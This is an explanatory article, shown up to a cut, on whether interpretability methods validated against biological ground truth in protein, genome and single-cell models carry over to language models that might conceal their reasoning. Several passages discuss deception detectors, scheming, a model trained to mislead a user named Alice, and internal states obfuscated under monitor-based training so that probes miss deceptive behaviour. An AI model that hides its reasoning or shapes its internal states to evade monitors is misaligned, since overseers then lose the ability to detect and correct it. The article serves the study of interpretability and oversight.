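# Does interpretability validated on biological models hold for language models that might hide their reasoning?

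## What does it mean to validate an interpretability method on a biological model?

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. The network turns its input into numbers, passes them through a series of layers, and produces a prediction. Anyone with the network's files can record every number it computes, but working out what the numbers represent is hard. Researchers have built tools for this, mostly on language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They do this partly for safety, because such a tool might reveal that a model is deceiving people even when its text gives no sign of it.

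Nobody should rely on an interpretability method before testing it, and a test needs known answers. Some researchers look for those answers in biology. A biological model is a network trained on protein sequences, DNA or gene-expression data, all of which laboratories have studied for decades. Validating an interpretability method on such a model means extracting something from the network's internal states and checking it against a record produced independently of the network.

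### What biological models learn to predict

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. Developers of protein language models usually hide some of the letters at random and train the network to fill them in. *Integrating Protein Language Models with Multimodal Embeddings to Accelerate Function Prediction* gives 15 percent as the typical share. Other protein models predict the next amino acid from the ones before it. ESM-2, a family of models from Meta, is trained to fill in hidden letters, using data that don't include what a protein does or how it folds. But *Trainable subnetworks reveal insights into structure knowledge organization in protein language models* explains that because the sequence determines the fold, a network that predicts hidden letters well can come to encode structure. Researchers can then look for that structure inside the network.

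Genome models work similarly on DNA. The Arc Institute's Evo 2 predicts the next letter in very long sequences. If part of a sequence identifies the species, the model can use that to predict the rest.

Single-cell models use measurements of how active thousands of genes are in one cell. Two that recur in this literature are scGPT and Geneformer. scGPT predicts hidden activity values from the values of the other genes. Geneformer receives a list of a cell's genes ordered by activity and predicts which genes are missing from it.

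### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

Each layer of a network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of the input. The smallest ESM-2 model has six layers, each of which computes 320 numbers per amino acid, so a protein of 200 amino acids yields 200 activations, or 64,000 numbers, at every layer.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether those numbers register the Nudix box, a short pattern of amino acids that recurs in many proteins and includes a site that binds a metal ion. One tool for this is a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a single property from a model's activations. The researcher collects activations from amino acids inside and outside known Nudix boxes and fits a formula such as

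$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{w}$ holds one learned weight for each number in $\mathbf{x}$, $b$ is a learned offset, and $\sigma$ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. If $p$ is accurate on proteins that weren't used in the fitting, the activations carry the information. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) calls the probe the most commonly proposed technique for detecting deception in language models. For that task, the two classes are honest and deceptive instead of Nudix and not Nudix.

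A probe can find only the concepts its builder chose to look for, and training it requires labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which trains without labels, is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. This is useful because a single number in an activation rarely matches a single concept. One number may rise for several unrelated things, which researchers call superposition.

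Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained SAEs on every layer of the smallest ESM-2, using five million protein sequences. The standard design has two halves, and Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, write them out for protein models. The encoder turns an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of length $d$ into a much longer list $\mathbf{z}$ of length $n$:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

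The matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and the two offsets are learned numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative entry with zero. In *InterPLM*, $d$ is 320 and $n$ is 10,240. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the long list:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is one dictionary item, itself a list of $d$ numbers, and $z_i$ is the amount of that item in the mixture. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small:

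$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert_1$$

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activation is from the original. The second adds up the entries of $\mathbf{z}$, which penalizes the SAE for every item it uses, with a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. Without that penalty, the SAE could reproduce 320 numbers from 10,240 items in countless ways, and no item would need to mean anything by itself. Another design, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $K$ largest entries. Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools, used a variant of TopK on layer 26 of Evo 2 and says it had developed the techniques on language models.

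A feature is one item in the dictionary, and ideally it matches one concept. The formula doesn't guarantee this match, because it rewards accurate reconstruction and sparse use of features and has no term for biology. Researchers therefore name the features afterwards. Simon and Zou's feature 939, from the fourth layer of ESM-2, activates on a single amino acid, always at the same position in the Nudix box. They could label it a Nudix box feature because a protein database already marked where the Nudix boxes are.

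Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary SAE features are hard to name because they often mix several concepts. They use biological labels during training so that chosen features line up with chosen concepts. Because such a feature has been trained to match its labels, its agreement with biology counts as a finding about the model only if it also holds for proteins outside the training set.

### What counts as ground truth in biology

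Ground truth is an independent record of the right answer. For proteins, the usual record is Swiss-Prot, a database where curators note each protein's binding sites, motifs and other functional parts. Simon and Zou converted the notes for 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins into labels on individual amino acids, covering 433 concepts. They then measured how well the amino acids where each feature is active match those labeled with each concept.

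Simon and Zou scored each match between a feature and a concept by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the feature's active positions that carry the concept's label. Recall is normally the share of labelled positions where the feature is active, so a feature that marks only a small part of a long domain scores low. One feature was active on exactly two positions in every tyrosine recombinase domain, a region hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision was perfect, but its recall was 0.011. Simon and Zou therefore counted recall as the share of domains in which the feature was active anywhere, which raised this feature's recall to 1.0. They matched features to concepts on one half of the proteins and scored the matches on the other half. As a control, they ran the whole procedure on a copy of ESM-2 with its weights shuffled, where a method that detects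 learned biology should find none.

Goodfire compared the internal states of Evo 2, a genome model, with published family trees of more than 2,400 bacterial species. Goodfire said that scientific domains, unlike language modelling, can often provide at least approximate ground truth of this kind.

Researchers can check an interpretation of a single-cell model against experimental data. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) uses data from a laboratory screen that turned down 2,024 genes, one at a time, and measured the response of the other genes in more than 640,000 cells. If an interpretability method infers from the model that gene A controls gene B, the screen shows whether B's activity changed when A was turned down. That effect can still be indirect, with A acting on B through a third gene.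 The paper also uses TRRUST, a curated list of regulator genes and their targets.

These records are incomplete. Kendiukhov points out that TRRUST holds only a fraction of the true regulatory relationships, so a method's correct answer can be scored as wrong. Swiss-Prot has gaps too. Feature 939 was strongly active on one protein that had no Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, though every other protein with strong activity had one. Simon and Zou looked the protein up in InterPro, a separate database, and found a Nudix motif that was missing from Swiss-Prot. An error in the reference data therefore need not invalidate the test, as long as a second database or a new experiment can show which answer is right without consulting the network.

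These records describe proteins, species and cells, not ESM-2 or Geneformer. A match between a feature and a Swiss-Prot label shows that the network's activations track something real about the protein. It doesn't show whether the network uses that information in its predictions, which researchers test by altering the feature and watching the output.

### Why a language model's goals have no such record

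Researchers can check some findings about language models against known answers. For example, they can check whether a probe correctly identifies the language of a sentence or the positions of the pieces in a chess game the model is following. Beliefs and goals are harder to check, and a deception detector has to deal with both. Strategic deception means systematically causing a false belief in someone in order to reach some outcome, so labeling a transcript as strategically deceptive requires establishing what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

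The output alone does not settle either point. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind discuss a model that other researchers trained to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Its answers would mislead Alice, but the model is probably just producing a trained response to her name, without trying to make her believe anything in particular. If so, labeling its answers "strategic deception" in a dataset would be incorrect.

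Beliefs and desires together predict actions, so observers can infer what an animal believes from what it wants and what it does. They can fairly safely assume that it wants food, safety and mates. Smith and colleagues give several reasons why this inference is weaker for language models. Nobody knows what drives a language model has, if it has any, so its desires are unknown as well as its beliefs. Its apparent beliefs also shift with the wording of the prompt, and it may respond to a description of a situation by playing a role. When a person says one thing and does another, the action is better evidence of what they believe. In plain conversation, a model only produces text, so if it makes two contradictory statements, observers have no other action to check them against.

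They also raise a deeper doubt, that there may be no fact to record. For example, a man arrives at his office without his keycard and says he left it at home. Many descriptions of his belief fit his behaviour equally well, such as that the keycard is on the bed, in the bedroom, or in a coat pocket, and perhaps nothing makes one of them the true one. Beliefs still have meaning, since what he does next rules out many false descriptions. But an answer key for a model's beliefs might stay incomplete in a way that no second database could fix.

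### The testbed proposal

In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Eric Ho draws on this contrast between the two fields to propose scientific models as "an excellent testbed for new interpretability methods". His first reason is that their training data usually come from measurements of the physical world, "giving us ground truth we can benchmark against". His second is that many scientific models outperform people at a narrow task, so their internal representations must be fairly sophisticated, which makes them a harder test of a method than a toy network.

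Ho also hopes that the methods, once they are good enough, will help with alignment and auditing, which the same essay lists among their main applications. The essay names scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers, as something that is hard to monitor without access to the model's insides. Ho discusses the testbed under scientific discovery, and doesn't explain how work on it would lead to these other applications.

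Advocates of work on single-cell models make similar arguments and add others. The models are small. Kendiukhov examined a version of Geneformer with 316 million parameters and could score all 324 of its attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in the input. Better tools for such models also help biomedical research directly, and these advocates see less danger in improving a narrow biological model than in improving a general one. Their argument most relevant to auditing is that a biological model is not the kind of system that could strategically deceive the person studying it, which rules out one possible explanation for a surprising result.

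The step from validation in biology to trust in an audit of a language model can be set out like this:

1. The method recovers known facts from the activations of biological models.
2. Language models are similar networks.
3. So the method will also recover what is in the activations of language models, including goals that a model hides.

Researchers can test the first premise by measurement, using the databases and experiments above. Simon and Zou, for example, matched up to 2,548 features in a single layer of ESM-2 to Swiss-Prot concepts.

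Several facts support the second premise. ESM-2, scGPT and Geneformer are transformers, like most language models, and they also learn by predicting missing pieces of their data. The same SAE formula applies to activations from either kind of network. Researchers have also already transferred the tools between the fields, though in the opposite direction, developing them on language models and then applying them to biological models.

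For the conclusion to follow, the argument needs one more premise, which it leaves unstated:

- The model under examination does not shape its internal states in response to those who read them.

ESM-2 is a non-concealing model, meaning one with no training pressure or motive to mislead the people inspecting it. Its training score depended only on how well it predicted hidden amino acids. Simon and Zou trained their SAEs on its activations after that training had finished, and their results were not used to update its weights.

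A language model, by contrast, may be adjusted during training according to the output of a monitor, meaning any probe, SAE or other tool that reads activations to flag a behaviour. Smith and colleagues mention training as a possible use of a deception detector. One possible result, which the unstated premise rules out, is an obfuscated representation, an internal state that has changed so that the monitor misses what it was built to detect while the behaviour remains.

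## How well do the methods recover known biology?

The first premise of that argument is that interpretability methods recover known facts. Researchers have tested it most thoroughly on protein and genome models. Some of their experiments support stronger claims than others. A concept is *present* in a network if the activations differ systematically between inputs with and without it. It is *readable* if a tool fitted on some inputs also recovers it on others. The network *uses* the concept if altering the part of the activations that represents it changes the output as expected for that concept.

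### Scoring features against Swiss-Prot

Simon and Zou trained 20 SAEs with different settings on each of ESM-2's six layers. For each layer they kept the SAE whose features best matched Swiss-Prot on a small sample of proteins. They then scored its 10,240 features against the 433 concepts:

1. They rescaled each feature so that its highest value across 50,000 proteins was 1.
2. They turned it into an on-or-off signal by picking a threshold and counting the feature as on wherever it exceeded that value. They tried five thresholds between 0 and 0.8.
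3. They compared the amino acids where the feature was on with those that carried the concept's label, and computed F1. For each feature and concept they kept the threshold with the highest score.
4. They listed every pair of feature and concept that scored above 0.5 on half of the proteins, then checked which pairs scored above 0.5 again on the other half.

F1 combines precision $P$ with the per-domain recall $R$:

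$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a feature is on at 40 amino acids. Thirty of these lie in zinc fingers, small folds held together by a zinc atom, and they fall in 8 of the 10 zinc fingers in the data. Then precision $P$ is 30/40, or 0.75, recall $R$ is 8/10, or 0.8, and F1 is 1.2 / 1.55, or about 0.77. F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A feature that is on everywhere has a recall of 1, but if only 2 percent of amino acids lie in zinc fingers, its precision is 0.02 and its F1 is about 0.04. An ordinary average of precision and recall would be 0.51.

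Each layer has more than 4.4 million feature-concept pairs, and some would score well on one set of proteins by chance, so a feature counts as matched only if it passes on both halves of the proteins. The best layer has 2,548 matched features. The SAE features matched up to 143 of the 433 concepts.

Some of the matches are almost perfect. One feature had an F1 of 0.998 for the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, a family of proteins in bacterial membranes. Two other features with the same label scored 0.793 and 0.611 because they were also active in other barrel-shaped proteins, so their label is too narrow. Both still easily passed the cutoff of 0.5, which is low. A feature that is active somewhere in every labelled domain passes even when almost two thirds of its active positions are outside those domains.

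Because the matches held up on the second half of the proteins, the test establishes that these concepts are readable from ESM-2's activations.

### Single neurons and shuffled weights

A neuron here is one of the 320 numbers in an activation. Simon and Zou scored the neurons the same way to test whether the SAE was needed. At most 46 neurons in any layer passed, and together they matched 15 concepts.

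A layer has 32 times as many features as neurons, so the raw counts of 46 neurons and 2,548 features exaggerate the gap. They are about 14 percent of the neurons and 25 percent of the features. The difference between 15 and 143 concepts is more informative, because it suggests that ESM-2 spreads most concepts over many neurons, as superposition would predict. Both results come from the same activations, so the comparison measures how well the SAE separates concepts, and a low score for neurons doesn't mean the information is missing.

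Activations depend on the input as well as on the network, so an SAE feature might also match a biological concept because the pattern was already obvious in the protein sequence. To test this, Simon and Zou trained new SAEs on activations from the copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. They found no features that matched Swiss-Prot concepts.

SAEs trained on the shuffled network still found hundreds of features that closely tracked single types of amino acid. The network had learned nothing, but its activations still depended on which amino acid it received, and the SAEs captured this dependence. A feature that tracks an amino acid is therefore no evidence of learning. Features that track binding sites are evidence of learning, because they disappeared when the weights were shuffled.

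Another control randomizes the dictionary instead of the network. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model trained to fold proteins and predict their functions, and applies SAEs to its internal states. A feature received a label only if it predicted a concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did. Under that rule, 13.7 percent of the features received one, compared with 1.1 percent in the untrained dictionary. This control shows how much the SAE's training contributed, but not how much the folding model had learned, because that model was not randomized.

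### What changes with a larger model

Simon and Zou studied a version of ESM-2 with only 8 million parameters. Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same scoring to a version with 3 billion. They compared the two models on 476 Swiss-Prot concepts, using dictionaries of 20,480 features for both. They also tried two SAE designs, TopK and Matryoshka. A Matryoshka SAE divides its dictionary into nested groups, and each group is trained to reconstruct the activation using only its own features. This pushes broad concepts into the smallest group and leaves the details to the larger ones.

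The table shows the number of concepts that at least one feature matched with an F1 above 0.5. The last row also counts some smaller categories that don't have their own rows.

| Type of concept | Concepts tested | 3 billion, Matryoshka | 3 billion, TopK | 8 million, Matryoshka | 8 million, TopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | 256 | 193 | 195 | 50 | 72 |
| Regions | 55 | 19 | 20 | 10 | 13 |
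| Motifs | 37 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Zinc fingers | 15 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| All concepts | 476 | 233 | 233 | 72 | 95 |

Model size mattered far more than the SAE's design. Most of the gain from the larger model came from domains, where high per-domain recall is also easiest to get. Short motifs remained hard to match even in the large model.

These counts depend on the set-up as well as the network. Simon and Zou matched up to 143 concepts in the same 8-million-parameter model with a smaller dictionary, another SAE design and a slightly different concept list. Parsan and colleagues also note that two SAEs can learn different features from the same data. So although a match is good evidence that a concept is readable, the lack of one is weak evidence that the concept is absent. The trend with size also rests on only two models.

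### Exon and intron features in Evo 2

In humans and many other organisms, a cell copies a gene into RNA, then cuts out stretches called introns and keeps the rest, called exons. Evo 2 trained on DNA letters without any record of where exons and introns begin and end.

In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues looked for the boundaries with an SAE trained on activations from one billion letters of DNA. They picked the features that were more active in stretches containing a known element than in stretches without it. In the human genome, they found one feature for coding regions and one for introns. A third was active on the first letters of an exon after an intron, and a fourth on the last letter of an exon before the next intron.

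The Evo 2 researchers chose these features for their fit with human annotations, so the fit alone proves little. They therefore tested the features on the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in Evo 2's training data, and report that the features successfully mapped its exons and introns. They give no error rate. This was also a fairly easy test of generalization, because mammals have similar gene structures.

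The same paper also describes a stricter design that uses a probe instead of an SAE. Brixi and colleagues divided 94 species into groups for fitting, tuning and testing, and placed human, mouse and zebrafish in the test group by hand. The probe learned to tell exons from introns in some species and was then tested on others. It had a hidden layer of 1,024 units, so it could do some of the computation itself. Its correct answers show that the activations contain enough information to identify exons, which is a weaker claim than saying that a single feature represents them.

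For another feature, Brixi and colleagues created the ground truth themselves, so they didn't have to rely on a database. They introduced mutations into thousands of human coding sequences and looked for features that responded. One feature was most active after mutations that shift the reading frame or end the protein early, which usually do more damage than swapping one DNA letter for another.

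The label "viral DNA" does not quite fit one feature in Evo 2. The feature was active on the annotated prophages of *E. coli*, which are stretches of viral DNA that have become part of the bacterium's genome. It was also active on the spacers in CRISPR arrays, which are short pieces of DNA that bacteria copy from viruses as part of their immune defence. But it stayed active when the researchers scrambled the letters of the spacers so that no viral sequence remained. They concluded that Evo 2 associates the spacers' position in the array with viruses and had not simply memorized viral sequences.

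*LAMBDA*, a separate benchmark for finding prophages with genome models, tested this feature on its own set of genomes. The feature identified prophages cleanly in some genomes, but in others its signal was noisy or it was active in the wrong places. It scored 0.636 on average, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, compared with 0.680 for a classifier built on Evo 2. The feature can detect prophages in new genomes, but less reliably than the *E. coli* example suggests.

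### The tree of life in Evo 2

A family tree gives a different kind of ground truth: the distance between any two species. Goodfire's *Finding the Tree of Life in Evo 2* (2025) tests whether distances between Evo 2's activations match distances between bacteria on a published tree. The distance between two species on the tree is the total length of the branches connecting them, which reflects the number of mutations that separate the species in 120 shared genes.

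Goodfire drew random regions covering about 5 percent of each species' genome, and averaged Evo 2's layer 24 activations across them into one list of numbers per species. It chose the regions independently for each species because the same gene from two related species would give the model nearly identical inputs, and therefore nearly identical activations, whatever the model had learned.

Goodfire then fitted a linear map from these lists to a ten-dimensional space, adjusting it so that similarity in the space matched closeness on the tree. The correlation between predicted and published distances was 0.98. To test the map on new data, Goodfire left out about 20 whole branches of the tree at a time, roughly a fifth of the species. The correlation for those branches was about 0.9. This is a harder test than leaving out random species, which would have close relatives in the fitting data.

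Evolutionary distance can be read from Evo 2's activations, even for groups of bacteria that the map was not fitted to, but it is less clear what Evo 2 has learned. Related bacteria tend to use the four DNA letters in similar proportions and to favour similar short combinations. Goodfire could predict the species' positions in the ten dimensions from how often combinations of up to four letters occur in each genome, with a correlation of about 0.9. Evo 2's activations may therefore reflect these letter patterns rather than ancestry itself.

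Goodfire does not report a control with shuffled weights, and one would be useful here. Simon and Zou's shuffled network still produced activations that reflected its input letters. If averaged activations from an untrained Evo 2 also reflected letter frequencies, they might contain part of the tree too. Goodfire leaves for later work the question of how the model uses the tree.

### Predictions on new data

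The best score of 2026 comes from a probe that predicts whether a genetic variant causes disease. Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes work with the Mayo Clinic on ClinVar, a database of human genetic variants and their effects on health. For each variant, the researchers ran the normal and the altered DNA through Evo 2. They then trained the probe on the difference between the activations.

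The probe reached an AUROC of 0.997 on 839,000 single-letter variants. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful variant gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe also scored 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which were not in its training data. Goodfire says the probe transferred to data on four human genes from deep mutational scanning, in which laboratories make many versions of a gene and measure how well each one works. That check matters more than another high score on ClinVar because it compares the probe's scores with experimental measurements.

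Brixi and colleagues had earlier trained a classifier on Evo 2's activations and laboratory measurements of variants in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. It reached an AUROC of 0.95 on test variants, which gives an idea of the accuracy possible on such data.

These results show that a probe can extract useful information about disease from Evo 2's activations, but they don't establish that the model represents disease itself. A variant that breaks a gene is unusual in many ways, and a probe can combine signals from all of these differences. Goodfire's paper is still under peer review, and in it Goodfire calls experimental validation "the necessary next step".

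A classifier might also predict well without a neural network, if the answer is easy to find in the sequence. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions made with and without a network's features. Hu and colleagues trained a simple classifier to sort microbial enzymes into 161 types according to the reactions they speed up. It used features from an SAE published by the developers of ESMC, a protein model with 6 billion parameters. Using only a list of the 64 most active features in each protein, the classifier was right on 78.9 percent of the test proteins. The same kind of classifier was right on 57.3 percent when it used only three-letter fragments of the sequence.

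But BLASTp, a standard program that finds the most similar known sequence, reached 80.5 percent without any neural network. So a close relative in the database is enough to identify the function of most of these enzymes. The SAE classifier beat BLASTp, with 85.6 percent, once it was also given the strength of each feature. The features were most useful for the 12.6 percent of test proteins for which BLASTp found no relative. The classifier's top five guesses included the correct type for 62.1 percent of these proteins.

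Hu and colleagues then removed whole types of enzyme from training and tested whether the classifier could place these unfamiliar enzymes in one of seven broad classes. It was correct in 47.7 percent of cases, compared with 26.6 percent using the three-letter fragments and 14.3 percent expected from random guessing. The classifier was wrong more than half the time, but its performance on enzyme types absent from training is good evidence of a general concept.

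*Decode-gLM* (2025) reports an SAE feature in the Nucleotide Transformer, another genome model, that corresponded to a stretch of DNA from cytomegalovirus, a human virus. The match looked like an error at first because the model's developers had left viral genomes out of the training data. The researchers traced the signal to viral contamination in the reference databases used for training, and they could confirm that contamination without the network.

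### Altering a feature and watching the output

Even a perfect match between learned features and known ones is only a correlation. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests SAEs on toy networks whose true features are known in advance. One SAE recovered those features with a precision of 1.00, but the paper still calls for an intervention before treating the match as causal. It proposes setting a feature to zero and comparing the change in the output that the feature should control with the average change in the other outputs. A ratio near 1 means that the intervention disrupted the outputs generally and had no specific effect on the expected one.

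A less specific test replaces the network's original activation with the SAE's reconstruction. In *RumiFold*, the F1 of the model's predicted functions fell only slightly, from 0.781 to 0.774, so the features together retain most of what the model needs to predict function. The test can't show what any one feature does, and *RumiFold* states that it did not remove or add individual features.

Simon and Zou altered three features in ESM-2 that were active on a repeating pattern in collagen, where every third amino acid is glycine. They gave ESM-2 a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three places after it, then raised each feature's value at the glycine only. This increased ESM-2's predicted probability of glycine at the hidden position, where the pattern would place another glycine.

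Simon and Zou repeated this with three features that track glycine wherever it occurs, with F1 scores of 0.995, 0.990 and 0.86. Raising these features changed the prediction only at the altered position. The intervention distinguished a feature for a repeating pattern from features for a single letter, and showed that the network uses the pattern feature to predict letters elsewhere. They chose glycine because the effect is easy to measure. For most of the biological concepts in their list, it is hard to say how raising a feature should change the output.

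Structure prediction provides a richer output for testing features. ESMFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, takes its input from the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2. Parsan and colleagues found a feature that tracked how strongly amino acids repel water, and turned it down while ESMFold predicted the shape of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. This should increase the predicted protein's exposed surface, because amino acids that attract water tend to sit on the outside. The exposed surface grew by 31.5 percent, while the overall fold changed little.

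The change also made ESM-2 favour different amino acids, which alone could have explained the new shape. Parsan and colleagues therefore gave ESMFold the correct sequence and altered only the activations at the last layer, and the exposed surface still grew. This is direct evidence that the prediction depends on this part of the activations, but it comes from one feature and one protein, and the researchers acknowledge that a simple probe might have produced the same effect.

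Other interventions have changed a model's output in ways that match known biology. *Decode-gLM* used a feature related to antibiotic resistance to steer the Nucleotide Transformer towards a specific mutation known to make bacteria resistant. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) found that removing a feature from the single-cell model Geneformer disturbed predictions for the genes in that feature's annotation 23 times as much, on average, as predictions for other genes.

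## Where do the methods fail on models that hide nothing?

The interventions that matched known biology mostly involved features researchers had chosen because their meaning was already clear. Broader tests on single-cell models have found several kinds of error. Geneformer and scGPT hide nothing, so any errors caused by concealment would add to these.

Most of this evidence comes from three preprints that Kendiukhov wrote alone in early 2026. All three study Geneformer and use the same laboratory screen of K562 cells, a human leukaemia cell line. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than agreement between three separate groups would be.

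### Reading gene regulation from attention

In a transformer, each attention head assigns a weight to every pair of positions in the input, which determines how much information passes from one position to the other. In Geneformer and scGPT, the positions are genes. Some researchers have treated a large weight between genes A and B as a sign that A regulates B, and have built maps of gene regulation from these weights. The weight for one pair of genes is called an attention edge.

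Kendiukhov put this reading through a stress test of 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests. They fall into five families:

1. **Simple baselines.** Can a statistic that needs no neural network predict as well as attention edges do?
2. **Added value.** Do attention edges improve a prediction that already uses such statistics?
3. **Confounders.** Does the signal survive after subtracting whatever the simple statistics can explain, or when the comparison includes only genes with similar statistics?
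4. **Removal.** Do predictions get worse without the heads that seem to carry regulation? This family includes checks that each removal really changed the network's internal states.
5. **Replication.** Do the results hold in other cell types, and in experiments that turn genes up instead of down?

The main task was to predict which genes respond when the laboratory turns another gene down. For each of 280 turned-down genes, Kendiukhov ranked about 2,000 others by the strength of their attention edge with it and checked whether the genes that had responded ranked higher. Edges from layer 13, which Kendiukhov had picked beforehand using brain tissue data, reached an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.703 for the plain correlation between two genes' activity across cells.

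A gene's variance, meaning how much its activity differs from cell to cell, scored 0.881 at predicting which genes respond when the laboratory turns another gene down. The variance is the same whichever gene is turned down, so it can't contain any information about which gene regulates which. It predicts well because genes with variable activity tend to respond to almost any intervention. A researcher who saw only attention's score of 0.704 might have concluded that attention had captured part of the regulatory network.

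To test whether attention edges contain something that variance lacks, Kendiukhov fitted a model to three statistics for each gene: its average activity, its variance, and how often the measurement misses it. Together they scored 0.895. Adding attention edges lowered the score by 0.0004, and adding correlations lowered it by 0.002. The data covered 559,720 pairs of genes, enough by Kendiukhov's estimate to detect a gain of 0.005 almost every time. There was also no meaningful gain in harder tests, such as predicting for genes left out of the fitting.

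The tests for confounders help to explain why. Attention edges from Geneformer matched the TRRUST list of known regulators and targets with an AUROC of 0.66. After Kendiukhov subtracted the part that gene statistics could predict, this fell to 0.54, close to chance. Subtracting the co-expression of each gene pair instead left 97 percent of attention's association with TRRUST. Attention therefore captures more than co-expression, despite the paper's title. Its regulatory signal is real, but for predicting the effects of an intervention, it duplicates information from the properties of single genes.

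In the replication in RPE1 cells, which come from the retina, the gene statistics alone reached 0.942, and adding attention raised this by only 0.0001. Attention edges at layer 15 reached 0.748, compared with 0.658 for correlation, because attention tracked the gene statistics more closely. When the experiment turned genes up in K562 cells, attention did worse than correlation, at 0.55 against 0.65.

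The choice of score can reverse a conclusion. Kendiukhov extracted attention edges from scGPT using 200, 1,000 and 3,000 cells, and compared them with TRRUST, a database of known regulatory pairs. A score that counted only each gene's 100 strongest edges fell in all nine runs when the number of cells increased from 200 to 1,000. AUROC, which uses the whole ranking, rose from 0.86 to 0.93 between 200 and 3,000 cells. The data contained only 51 known pairs among about 3.7 million candidates, so the first score depended on a few matches.

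Kendiukhov's stress test had no decisive positive control, meaning a case where regulation was known to be present in recoverable form and the tests found it. No existing method recovers causal regulation reliably at this scale, so none could serve as the control. Some of the negative results could therefore come from limits of the tests rather than of the models.

### Removing the heads that match known regulation

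Kendiukhov scored each of Geneformer's 324 attention heads by how well its edges matched TRRUST, switched off the best-scoring heads, and repeated the prediction task. The table shows how much the AUROC fell from its original 0.704.

| Number of heads removed | Best match with TRRUST | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 | 0.0029 |
| 20 | 0.0003 | 0.0071 |
| 50 | 0.0021 | 0.0002 |

Only the losses from removing 10 and 20 random heads were statistically significant. Kendiukhov concludes that the heads most aligned with known regulation matter less than random ones. This would be an example of a signal that researchers can read but that the model's performance doesn't depend on.

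The results call for caution because removing 50 random heads had almost no effect, so the damage doesn't grow steadily with the number removed. It may depend on which heads the random draw included. The significant losses are also tiny, at less than one hundredth of an AUROC point.

The results also depend on which outcome is measured. As a check, Kendiukhov flattened the attention patterns of ten of the best-matching heads, so that every gene received equal weight. This changed Geneformer's own output 23 times as much as flattening ten random heads did. Kendiukhov takes this as evidence that the intervention worked and that the unchanged AUROC is a real finding. But it also suggests that these heads, though dispensable for the stress test's prediction task, matter more than random ones to the predictions Geneformer was trained to make.

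That task may also have been unable to detect some of the removals. Its AUROC comes from attention edges, and the starting value of 0.704 is the figure for layer 13. If every run used layer 13's edges, removing anything later in the network could not have changed the result. That would explain why the AUROC did not change at all when all 18 heads in layer 14 were removed, or when the feed-forward blocks, which follow the attention heads within each layer, were disabled in layers 13 to 15. Disabling the block in layer 8 lowered the AUROC by 0.005. Attention matches TRRUST best in layer 15, so many of the best-matching heads may come too late for the test to detect their removal.

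The comparison with gene statistics is therefore stronger evidence than removing heads. It shows that attention edges are redundant for predicting the screen's results, whatever role the heads play inside Geneformer.

### Why patching one component at a time can mislead

Activation patching is a common way to find which parts of a network produce a behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two inputs that lead to different outputs, such as two prompts with different names. They then rerun it on the first input, but replace one component's activation with the one recorded on the second input, and measure how much the output changes. They repeat this for each component, rank the components by effect, and treat the top ones as the mechanism behind the behaviour.

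This ranking can go wrong when components interact. Suppose two heads feed an output that is 1 on the first input and 0 on the second. If either head alone is enough to keep the output at 1, patching only one of them changes nothing. Both heads then score 0, although together they account for the whole effect. If both heads are needed to keep the output at 1, patching either one lowers it to 0. Each head then scores 1, and the scores add up to twice the total effect.

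Kendiukhov measured how far real scores are from adding up. Let $TE$ be the total effect of changing the input, and $\hat{m}_i$ the effect of patching component $i$ alone. The part that the separate effects fail to account for is

$$R = TE - \sum_i \hat{m}_i$$

Some of this could be measurement noise, so Kendiukhov subtracted a margin based on the standard error of $R$:

$$A_{\mathrm{lb}} = \max\big(0,\ |R| - 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}(R)\big)$$

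A positive $A_{\mathrm{lb}}$ is a lower bound on the non-additivity, the gap between the total effect and the sum of the separate effects. For example, if the total effect is 1, the separate effects sum to 0.2 and the standard error is 0.04, then $A_{\mathrm{lb}}$ is about 0.72.

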